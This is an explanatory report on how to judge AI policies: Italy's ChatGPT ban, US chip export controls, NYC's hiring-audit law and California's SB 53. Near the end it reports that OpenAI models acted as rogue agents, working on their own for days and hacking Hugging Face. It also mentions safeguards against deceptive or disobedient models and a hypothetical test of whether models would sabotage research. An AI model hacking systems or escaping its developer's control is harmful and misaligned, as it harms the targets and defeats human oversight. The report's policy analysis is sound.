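When no single country is a good comparison, researchers can sometimes use a mixture of countries. This method, called synthetic control, builds an artificial Italy from other countries, weighted to match the real one before the policy. Suppose some measure stood at 24 in Italy, 20 in France and 30 in Portugal before the policy. A mixture of 60% France and 40% Portugal also gives 24. If France then rises to 21 and Portugal to 32, the mixture rises to 25.4. If Italy is at 23 by then, the estimated effect is 23 − 25.4 = −2.4. Researchers choose the weights to match Italy over a long period, because almost any country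 can match another at a single moment.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used a more elaborate version of this method to see whether Italians evaded the ban. A virtual private network, or VPN, can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points higher on Google's scale of search interest than the estimate for Italy without the ban. They averaged about 21 points higher over the working week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9%, although ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

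When people evade a ban, the estimates understate its effect on those who lose access. If a quarter of Italian programmers kept using ChatGPT and the ban did not affect them, a measured fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 8.5% among those who lost access. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking only at the first week, when they expected few people to have VPNs. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, which weakens this check.

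Researchers have to correct for the dilution if they want to know how useful ChatGPT was, but not if they are judging the ban, because evasion and the time people spend on it are part of the ban's effect.

The ban did reduce AI use to some extent. Bertomeu and colleagues used software to check analysts' reports for AI-written text, and found fewer signs of it in reports by analysts in Italy during the ban. Italians could also have switched to other tools. The researchers disagree about which rival chatbots were available in Italy at the time, but GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, still worked.

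### The outcome the ban was meant to improve

The regulator banned ChatGPT to protect privacy, but all these studies measure work, forecasts, reviews or share prices. A fall in programmers' output would be a harmful side effect of the ban, not evidence that it backfired. To tell whether it backfired, an evaluator would need to know whether it made Italians' personal data less safe.

The ban may have helped, since OpenAI introduced new rights before it restored the service. But OpenAI offered those rights to people across Europe. If the rights improved privacy equally in Italy and France, difference-in-differences would estimate an effect of zero, because it would subtract the French improvement from the Italian one. People who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT also kept giving it their data. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed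 or isolated the data it had already used in training.

### Effects that these comparisons miss

A natural experiment needs a group that the policy does not affect. If every country paused AI development on the same day, there would be no such group. Even in Italy, Bertomeu and colleagues could show that exposed companies lost value relative to others, but not how the ban affected the economy. The stock market as a whole showed no significant change. They warn that this doesn't prove the ban was harmless, because gains for some companies could have offset losses for others, and because there is no reliable way to tell how the whole market would have moved without the ban.

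Slow effects are also hard to measure. Most people expected ChatGPT to return to Italy, so few companies had reason to retrain staff or move work abroad, as they might under a permanent ban. Such changes are more likely to appear over a longer period, but Italy and France are also more likely to differ for other reasons. Older policies can help. For example, a US export rule from 2007 has become part of the debate over chips.

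The estimate can also go wrong when a policy affects the comparison group. Suppose a country bans an AI tool that fraudsters use, and its fraud cases fall from 100 to 90. Some fraudsters move to the neighboring country used for comparison, where cases rise from 100 to 110. Difference-in-differences gives −10 − 10 = −20, so the ban appears to prevent 20 cases, although the total across both countries hasn't changed. An evaluator can catch this displacement by adding up the cases in both countries or by using a more distant country for comparison.

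In the Italian case, the error could go either way. If customers moved from Italian companies to foreign rivals, the ban would look more harmful to Italian companies than it was. But France, Spain and Germany announced investigations of ChatGPT during the ban, which may have lowered the comparison companies' shares and made the ban look less harmful. Bertomeu and colleagues got similar results for share prices when they used only British companies for comparison, which makes the investigations less worrying but doesn't address the possible error from customers switching.

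Rare disasters are an even harder problem. If neither country has ever had a particular kind of AI catastrophe, all four numbers in the table are zero, so the estimated effect is also zero, no matter how much the policy changed the risk.

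## Chip export controls: a policy with evidence on both sides

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules in November 2023, and in November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. There is more evidence about these controls than about most AI policies, with some suggesting that they hold China back and some that they help it.

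*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research centre, reports that US officials first wanted to keep advanced chips with uses in space and defence from Chinese companies, and later to restrict the equipment for making those chips too. The rules also apply to many foreign companies whose products depend on US technology, but they exclude older kinds of chips, such as those in cars and household electronics. Many supporters have the broader aim of preserving the US lead in AI.

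Supporters say the controls deprive Chinese AI of computing power because China can't yet make enough advanced chips for itself. Critics reply that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips and a captive market to sell them in. Economists call this induced innovation. The analyst Dan Wang makes the stronger claim that "on net, American restrictions have accelerated China's innovation drive".

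Both accounts could be true at different times. The controls backfire as a limit on Chinese AI only if China ends up with more capable AI than it would have had without them.

### What happened after the 2007 rule

The most detailed evidence for the critics comes from an older policy. In July 2006 the US government published a draft rule covering 77 types of products with both civilian and military uses. It dropped 18 of them after a review, and the final rule of June 2007 covered the other 59. Exporters needed a licence to sell these products to China if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. Many exporters avoided any sale that might get them into legal trouble.

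Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the 18 dropped products to build a comparison group. They followed Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007, and firms that had imported only dropped ones. The difference-in-differences estimates run to 2013:

| Outcome | Effect on firms that had imported controlled products |
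|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development (R&D) spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Inventors applying for patents | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

The firms replaced some of the lost American goods with imports from elsewhere, but not nearly all. They also innovated more, and did not just copy what they could no longer buy, since their patents in unrelated fields rose by 41.6%. Private companies accounted for most of the increase. The number of patents later granted rose too, which makes it less likely that firms were just filing applications for foreign inventions.

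Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those products rose by 361%, but from a very low level, from about 2 a year per 100 suppliers to about 9. Their other patents did not clearly change.

The rise in R&D spending is less certain than the rise in patents. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one, only the rise in patents remained statistically significant. The percentages are also approximate. Total patents appear to have risen slightly less than either related or unrelated patents, which would be impossible in a simple count but can happen here because the researchers transformed the data to handle the many firms with no patents. The share of firms applying for any patent is easier to interpret. It rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 3 more firms in every 100.

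The supplier result depends on tax invoices that begin in 2014, so the researchers had to assume that firms had the same suppliers before then. Some companies may have become suppliers by 2014 because they had invented a replacement for an American product, and including them would exaggerate the effect.

Officials chose the 18 dropped products based on how useful each was to the military, how much of it the US exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere, not at random. If the Chinese government was also giving extra support to the most militarily useful technologies, that support could explain some of the increase in patents. The two groups of firms did not show different trends in patenting before 2007, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a change in Chinese policy at about the same time.

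### Why more patents need not mean that the controls failed

Patents are a proxy outcome, because the US government adopted the 2007 rule to limit China's military capabilities, and a firm can apply for many patents without making anything as good as the part it used to import. The affected firms imported less than half the controlled goods they otherwise would have, and their sales fell slightly. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting gains in technology or productivity, and whether the benefits of the controls outweighed their costs.

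Even if the new products are good, they have to make up for the lost imports before the policy backfires. Suppose a country gets 100 units of computing power a year, of which it imports 90 and makes 10. Without controls, imports would stay at 90 and domestic production would grow by 20% a year. Controls cut imports to 20, but domestic production then grows by 40% a year. After t years, the effect on the country's annual supply is:

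effect = 10(1.4ᵗ − 1.2ᵗ) − 70

| Year | Supply without controls | Supply with controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | −70 |
| 3 | 107 | 47 | −60 |
| 7 | 126 | 125 | about 0 |
| 9 | 142 | 227 | +85 |

In this example, the controls work for seven years and then backfire. The country doesn't make up its accumulated losses until year 11. A researcher who counted only domestic chips would conclude that the controls backfired from the first year. If imports would have grown without the controls, which is likely for AI chips, the reversal would come even later.

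Whether the controls are worthwhile therefore depends partly on which years matter most. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within five years may not care much about a stronger Chinese chip industry in year 9, while someone who expects decades of rivalry might think the early gain doesn't justify it.

### How far 2007 resembles 2022

In both cases, the US acted mostly alone and restricted technology with military uses, and Chinese firms had reason to look for replacements. Some of the products restricted in 2007 were semiconductors. The earlier episode is therefore good evidence that export controls can increase innovation in the country they target.

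The evidence from the 2007 rule is weaker on how much AI computing power Chinese innovation will provide. That rule covered many kinds of industrial goods, and some firms could buy them in other countries. The recent rules cover whole categories of chips and machines for any Chinese buyer, and they extend to many foreign sellers. A firm that loses access to an American machine part might design another in a year or two, but replacing advanced chips requires a factory full of machines that only a few companies in the world can make.

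The Chinese government also has more money to spend on replacements than it did in 2007, and companies can expect the restrictions to last, so the incentive to innovate is probably stronger now. The 2007 study followed firms for about six years, and the same period after October 2022 won't end until late 2028. Six years is not long in most industries, but in AI it covers several generations of models.

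### Effects on listed companies and on trade

The US also restricts exports to particular companies by putting them on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to sell US technology to a listed company, and officials usually refuse one if the company is Chinese. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared listed companies with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of a company's ability to meet its debts.

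These effects are much larger than the 3.4% fall in sales after 2007, probably because listing cuts a company off from nearly all US technology instead of a limited set of products. But the study may understate how many companies failed, because it required at least three years of data after listing, which excluded any company that collapsed sooner. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entities on the list had enough financial data.

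The study may also overstate how much activity stopped. A listed company could move its business to a new firm that isn't on the list. Albertson and colleagues could not track such firms, so their data would show only the old company shrinking. They also cite several studies that found more R&D and patenting among listed companies. Companies can shrink while becoming more innovative, as happened after 2007.

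Displacement is easier to see in trade. Bonnet and colleagues studied monthly exports of chips, chipmaking equipment and related goods from the US, the EU and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They found the controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21% but had no clear effect on US equipment exports. Equipment exports to China from the other economies rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the EU and 65% for Japan, and became clear after about eight months. Taiwan, whose chip industry has close ties to the US, sold less.

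On this evidence, the controls did not stop China from buying more chipmaking equipment. However, the most advanced machines remained off limits, and Chinese factories may have bought less advanced ones to make older types of chips, which the US never meant to restrict. It is also hard to separate the effect of the controls from that of China's own plans in this comparison. If the government was already paying for new chip factories, Chinese demand for equipment would have risen more than demand elsewhere even without the controls, and some of that rise would look like a response to US policy.

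The controls can also hurt American companies. Bonnet and colleagues cite research showing that US suppliers lost profits, market value and jobs when their Chinese customers came under export controls, and another study that found the suppliers innovated less. If suppliers do innovate less, the controls erode some of the technological lead they are supposed to protect.

### Chips made in China

Total computing power in China is a better measure of the controls' effect than the growing share of Chinese chips in its data centres, which critics often point to. That share can rise even if Chinese companies make no more chips than before. If a country buys 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones, and controls reduce the foreign chips to 20, the domestic share rises from 20% to 50% while the total falls from 100 to 40.

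China is far behind by that measure. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while the American company Nvidia will make about 6 million. Huawei's best chip also has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is about 25 times smaller than Nvidia's.

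Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030. To fit more computing power on a chip, manufacturers need advanced lithography machines, which print tiny circuits on silicon. US controls restrict sales of these machines to China, and Chinese versions probably won't be ready until after 2030. Huawei can partly compensate by making bigger chips and connecting thousands of them, but bigger chips cost more and have more defects, and connecting more chips makes it harder for them to exchange data quickly.

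The result is visible in data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has a capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China and 72% to the US.

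None of these figures is an estimate of the controls' effect, because China might have had less computing power than the US anyway. The explanation based on lithography machines is stronger evidence, since it identifies what Huawei lacks and why the company can't buy it. The controls have probably helped Huawei find customers but made it harder to supply them. Without the controls, Huawei could make better chips, but many Chinese developers would prefer Nvidia's.

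### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

Chinese developers have had ways to get around the controls. Parekh (2026), in the technology industry newsletter *AI*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models.

Smuggling is the hardest to measure, because everyone involved tries to hide it. US officials consider it a serious problem. In November 2026 they required licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Smuggling also makes official trade figures overstate the effect of the controls. If recorded sales to China fall by 100,000 chips but smugglers bring in 40,000, the controls have reduced China's supply by only 60,000.

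Chinese developers could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries and train models on them over the internet, without importing any. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the South China Morning Post, rentals gave China computing power equivalent to about 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and would provide 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are each worth perhaps half to three-quarters of an H100, so rentals may have given China about as much computing power as a year of Huawei's production.

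The November 2026 rule is supposed to close this route. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent company there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting around the existing limits on chip shipments.

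The Chinese developer Moonshot usually has six months between major releases. It expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is useful evidence because Moonshot knows its own needs, but it is a forecast, and a company that wants foreign chips has a reason to emphasise the harm. Moonshot does have a shortage of computing power. In July it stopped taking new subscribers three days after presenting Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

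In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, so it can learn some of what the stronger model does while using less computing power. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that developers were using American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The documents are good evidence that the practice is common, but not of how much worse Chinese models would be without it.

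Distillation can narrow a gap more easily than reverse one, because a developer needs a stronger model to learn from. It also lets a developer score well with much less computing power than its rivals. Chip controls do not directly affect distillation, but American developers can make it harder by detecting and blocking suspicious accounts.

They tightened those defences at about the same time as the government restricted renting. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, to both measures. The overlap makes it difficult to tell how much each contributed. Any delay within a week of the new rule may also have begun earlier for other reasons.

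The November rule could still become a useful natural experiment, because some Chinese developers depended heavily on rented chips while others mostly used chips in China. If both groups relied equally on distillation, a difference-in-differences comparison of their release dates and test scores would separate the rule's effect from that of the stricter defences. The comparison would understate the rule's effect if the first group started competing with the second for chips in China, because both groups would then have less computing power.

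### The gap between Chinese and American models

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and the best closed models are American. The gap between open and closed models is therefore a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

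Other measures give larger gaps. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open model on tests of hacking ability, China's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Epoch AI put the average gap on its general index of capabilities at four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found gaps of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, even unintentionally if its questions end up in their training data, so the private tests may be more reliable.

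The trend isn't clear either. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But on general abilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. All these figures leave out unreleased models, so the true gap is larger if American developers keep their best models private for longer.

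Suppose the American lead over China in AI is three months. Whether the controls have helped depends on what the lead would have been without them, so a short lead doesn't prove that they have failed, as critics may claim. If the lead would have been one month, the controls have added two. If it would have been five months, perhaps because Chinese developers would have felt less pressure to use chips efficiently, the controls have backfired. We can't observe what the lead would have been, and there is no similar country without controls to compare China with.

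The estimated effect of the controls depends on how much computing power matters. As a rough calculation, suppose Chinese developers would have had three times as much of it without the controls. Kolt and colleagues report that training runs grow about 4.5-fold a year, which means they triple in almost nine months. If computing power were all that mattered, the controls would have delayed Chinese models by about that long, and China would be six months ahead without them. Few people believe that, so either the controls have removed less computing power than assumed or other things, such as better training methods and distillation, matter a great deal. Still, the calculation shows that a small remaining gap is compatible with a large effect.

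Test scores also don't measure everything chips are used for. A developer with few chips may be able to train one excellent model, but it can't run as many AI agents, try as many research ideas or serve as many customers as a developer with more, as with Moonshot's closed subscriptions. If AI does more of the work of AI research, this shortage could slow the development of later models even though it has hardly affected current scores.

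Most of the measured gap also comes from a period when Chinese developers could rent foreign chips, a large loophole in the controls. The gap is therefore a poor guide to how the controls will work if the loophole closes. Slower releases could widen the gap considerably. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. If each new model were about two months behind at release, the gap would vary between two and eight months with a release every six months, and between two and 14 months with a release every 12. This assumes that no other Chinese developer releases something better in the meantime.

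### China's drive for self-sufficiency

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign technology long before October 2022, which gives supporters of the controls a good reply to the claim that the controls created China's chip industry. It launched its Made in China 2025 programme in 2015, and Bonnet and colleagues also mention a national plan for integrated circuits. They found that China's production capacity had, if anything, grown during the controls, but thought these long-standing plans probably supported the growth.

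If China would have built the industry anyway, the controls caused less of its growth. In the earlier example, suppose domestic production would have grown by 35% a year without controls, rather than 20%, and still grows by 40% with them. The controls then start to increase total supply between years 9 and 10, rather than around year 7.

The controls may still have made a difference despite China's early start. A government can subsidise a chip factory, but private companies may still prefer to buy a better American chip. The increase in innovation after 2007 came mostly from private firms, which suggests that losing access to imports can change the behaviour of companies that government plans had not reached. The US had also started restricting sales to Huawei before 2022, so China's later efforts were partly a response to earlier controls.

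Researchers could better separate the two causes by comparing products covered by the same Chinese plans. If production of the chips that the US restricts grew much faster than expected, but production of unrestricted older chips did not, the controls would be the more likely cause. The comparison would need to account for advanced chips being harder to make, which could hide some of the effect.

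The channels differ in how quickly they act as well as in their direction:

| Channel | Direction | Strength of the evidence | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer US chips reach China | Slows Chinese AI | Fairly strong for trade; weak for the effect on models | Months |
| China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines | Slows Chinese AI | Fairly strong on the mechanism, but no estimate of the counterfactual | Years, probably until after 2030 |
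| Companies on the Entity List shrink | Slows Chinese technology firms | Moderate, from 149 companies | A few years |
| China buys equipment from other countries | Offsets the controls | Fairly strong for trade; weak for advanced chips | About eight months |
| Smuggling | Offsets the controls | Weak on its size | Probably months |
| Renting chips abroad | Offset the controls until November 2026 | Moderate | Months |
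| Distillation | Offsets the controls while American models lead | Fairly strong that it happens; weak on its size | Probably months |
| Chinese firms innovate and replace imports | Strengthens China's industry | Fairly strong for patents after 2007; weak for AI chips | One to two years for patents; longer for competitive chips |
| US suppliers lose Chinese customers | Weakens the US lead | Moderate for profits; weaker for innovation | Probably years for innovation |

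## Judging a policy whose results are slow, rare or hidden

The effects of chip export controls show up in trade figures and model releases. Many AI safety laws have fewer measurable effects, because their main purpose is to prevent catastrophes that have never happened. Natural experiments don't help, since there have been no catastrophes in places with these laws or in places without them. The results of other laws take years to appear or are visible only to the regulated companies.

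### What ten quiet years show

Suppose there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe each year without a policy. Analysts disagree about whether the policy halves this to 1% or does nothing. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that happening was:

if the policy works: 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

if it does nothing: 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817

Ten quiet years are therefore 0.904 / 0.817 = 1.11 times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. This number, called a likelihood ratio, measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance that the policy works at 1.11 / (1.11 + 1), or about 53%.

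Waiting longer helps very slowly, because each quiet year multiplies the ratio by only 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Reaching a ratio of 10 to 1 takes n years, where:

(0.99/0.98)ⁿ = 10

n = ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 227

Even if a policy backfired and raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 3%, there would still be a 74% chance of ten years without one. A catastrophe wouldn't settle whether the policy works either. In any one year, a catastrophe is twice as likely if the policy does nothing as if it works, so someone who began with even odds between the two would still give the policy a one in three chance of working after a catastrophe.

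Frequent events are much more informative than rare ones. Suppose a country averages 20 minor AI incidents a year, and a policy either halves that number or does nothing. Assuming incidents occur independently, a year with 10 of them is more than 20 times as likely if the policy works as if it does nothing. But minor incidents may not have the same causes as catastrophes. Companies could halve the number of leaked chat histories without making a model any less likely to escape their control.

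### Following the chain from rule to harm

When the harm is too rare to count, evaluators can test the steps by which the policy is supposed to reduce it. For the policy to work, companies must comply with it, compliance must change what they do, that change must remove hazards, and fewer hazards must lead to less harm.

A rule can reduce incidents by much less than the safety measure it requires, because some companies don't comply and others were already using the measure. Suppose the measure cuts a company's incidents by 40%, a new rule makes it compulsory, and half of all companies comply. If a quarter of those companies were already using the measure, the rule changed the behaviour of only 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of companies. Total incidents fall by 0.4 × 0.375 = 15%, assuming every company had the same number to begin with. If all the companies that comply were already using the measure,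 the rule doesn't reduce incidents at all, even though compliance is still 50%.

A broken link is good evidence that the policy isn't working as its makers intended, but an unbroken chain is weaker evidence that the policy helps, because it may do harm in another way. In the earlier hospital example, the safety standard halved the AI system's errors, but more errors reached patients because doctors checked less. Evaluators therefore need to trace the most plausible harmful chain as well as the intended one.

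### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for finding out whether one thing caused another in a single case. The investigator asks what evidence each explanation would lead us to expect, then looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test, which differ in how much we learn from finding the evidence and from failing to find it.

Suppose an AI developer starts testing whether its models would sabotage its own research, soon after California's disclosure law, SB 53, takes effect. Did the law cause this? The percentages below are invented:

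| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the law was the cause | Chance if it wasn't | If found | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company publicly supported the law | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 for | 1.5 to 1 against |
| Hoop | The company decided after the law looked likely to pass | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 for | 10 to 1 against |
| Smoking gun | An internal email justifies the tests by citing the law | 30% | 2% | 15 to 1 for | 1.4 to 1 against |
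| Doubly decisive | Complete minutes of the decision give the law as the main reason | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 for | 19 to 1 against |

Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing one is only weak support for it. Finding a smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, but not finding one means little, because most decisions leave no such evidence. Ten years without an incident are a very weak straw in the wind, so they barely support the claim that a policy works.

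Investigators can multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The email and the timing are not independent, because an email citing the law almost certainly dates from when the law existed or looked likely to pass.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it. The framework refers to the law by name, which is a smoking gun for the claim that the law produced the document. But Anthropic had already published a voluntary safety policy in 2023, so the claim that the law caused it to have a safety policy fails a hoop test. To find out whether the law changed what Anthropic's staff do, an investigator would need records such as budgets, test schedules and minutes of decisions.

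### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023, and researchers have studied it more closely than most AI laws. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check each tool for racial and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law doesn't limit how biased a tool may be. Its supporters expected publicity and the risk of discrimination cases to push employers towards fairer tools.

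*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether the rule led employers to comply. In late 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice to candidates.

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because a tool is covered only if it carries enough weight in the decision, for example if the employer relies on its score more than on anything else. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies can use identical software and only one has to publish an audit. From outside, a company that ignores the law looks the same as one that has no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but they couldn't tell how many were required to.

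Published audits are a less reliable guide to the rest because companies have incentives to keep audits secret. Fines for not publishing could reach about $547,500 a year, but publishing an unfavourable audit could help applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the company more. Auditors said in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes a similar point about rules on disclosing training data, where a developer may prefer a small fine to revealing evidence of copyright infringement.

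In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined whether the published audits could reveal bias. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits, which they believed were all that were public by November 2024. The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

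In 83% of the audits, the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in this example assessed another 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's ratio would be (45/120) / 0.5 = 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though this relies on an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

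Some auditors used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' results. Random scores give every group about the same chance of success, so such an audit will usually find little bias no matter how the tool treats real people.

The city's enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller audited it for July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department, so the lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance.

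The law did change some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. This is strong evidence that the law caused the change, because the company gave the law as its reason and kept the tools where the law didn't apply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers becoming more cautious.

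It is still unclear whether the law reduced discrimination. That depends partly on whether the people who replaced the tools were less biased, which the law's data can't show because employers don't have to audit human recruiters.

The city could fix its weak enforcement. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the enforcement agency now has more money and staff and is paying more attention to algorithmic decisions. If the city finds more violations over the next year, the increase will probably reflect better inspection rather than worse behaviour.

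### Voluntary commitments by AI developers

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024.

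The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which joined last, scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and most of the promises didn't require them to publish anything. Some companies also develop few models of their own, so they had less to protect. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little the public can check than of how safe the companies are.

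The scores also don't measure the effect of the commitments. A company that scored 83% might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which would at least give evaluators a claim to test.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties by requiring large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. Every three months by default, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office.

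Compliance is likely to be weak evidence of changed behaviour at first. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, so a developer could comply without doing anything new. The law might still help by making it harder for developers to drop safeguards when competition gets tougher. An evaluator who looked only for new safeguards would miss that benefit.

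Outsiders also struggle to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) observes that the law provides no systematic way to do so, and that enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls what the law provides "disclosure of intentions".

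In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards against deceptive or disobedient models that its own plan required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect tests. OpenAI had therefore written the plan, interpreted it and measured whether its own model had reached the threshold.

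Five months later, the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face worked independently for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder asking where the safeguards were now. The incident shows how quickly a judgement that safeguards aren't needed can go out of date. It doesn't prove that the February release broke the law, since different models were involved.

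SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But at an August hearing, a state official said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A count of official reports would therefore leave out one of the most serious AI incidents so far. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

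The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considered it too early to assess in detail how new laws in California, the EU and South Korea would affect companies' practices or actual risks. Later incidents have revealed gaps in California's law, but we can't tell from them how many others it prevented.

### How incident reports can mislead

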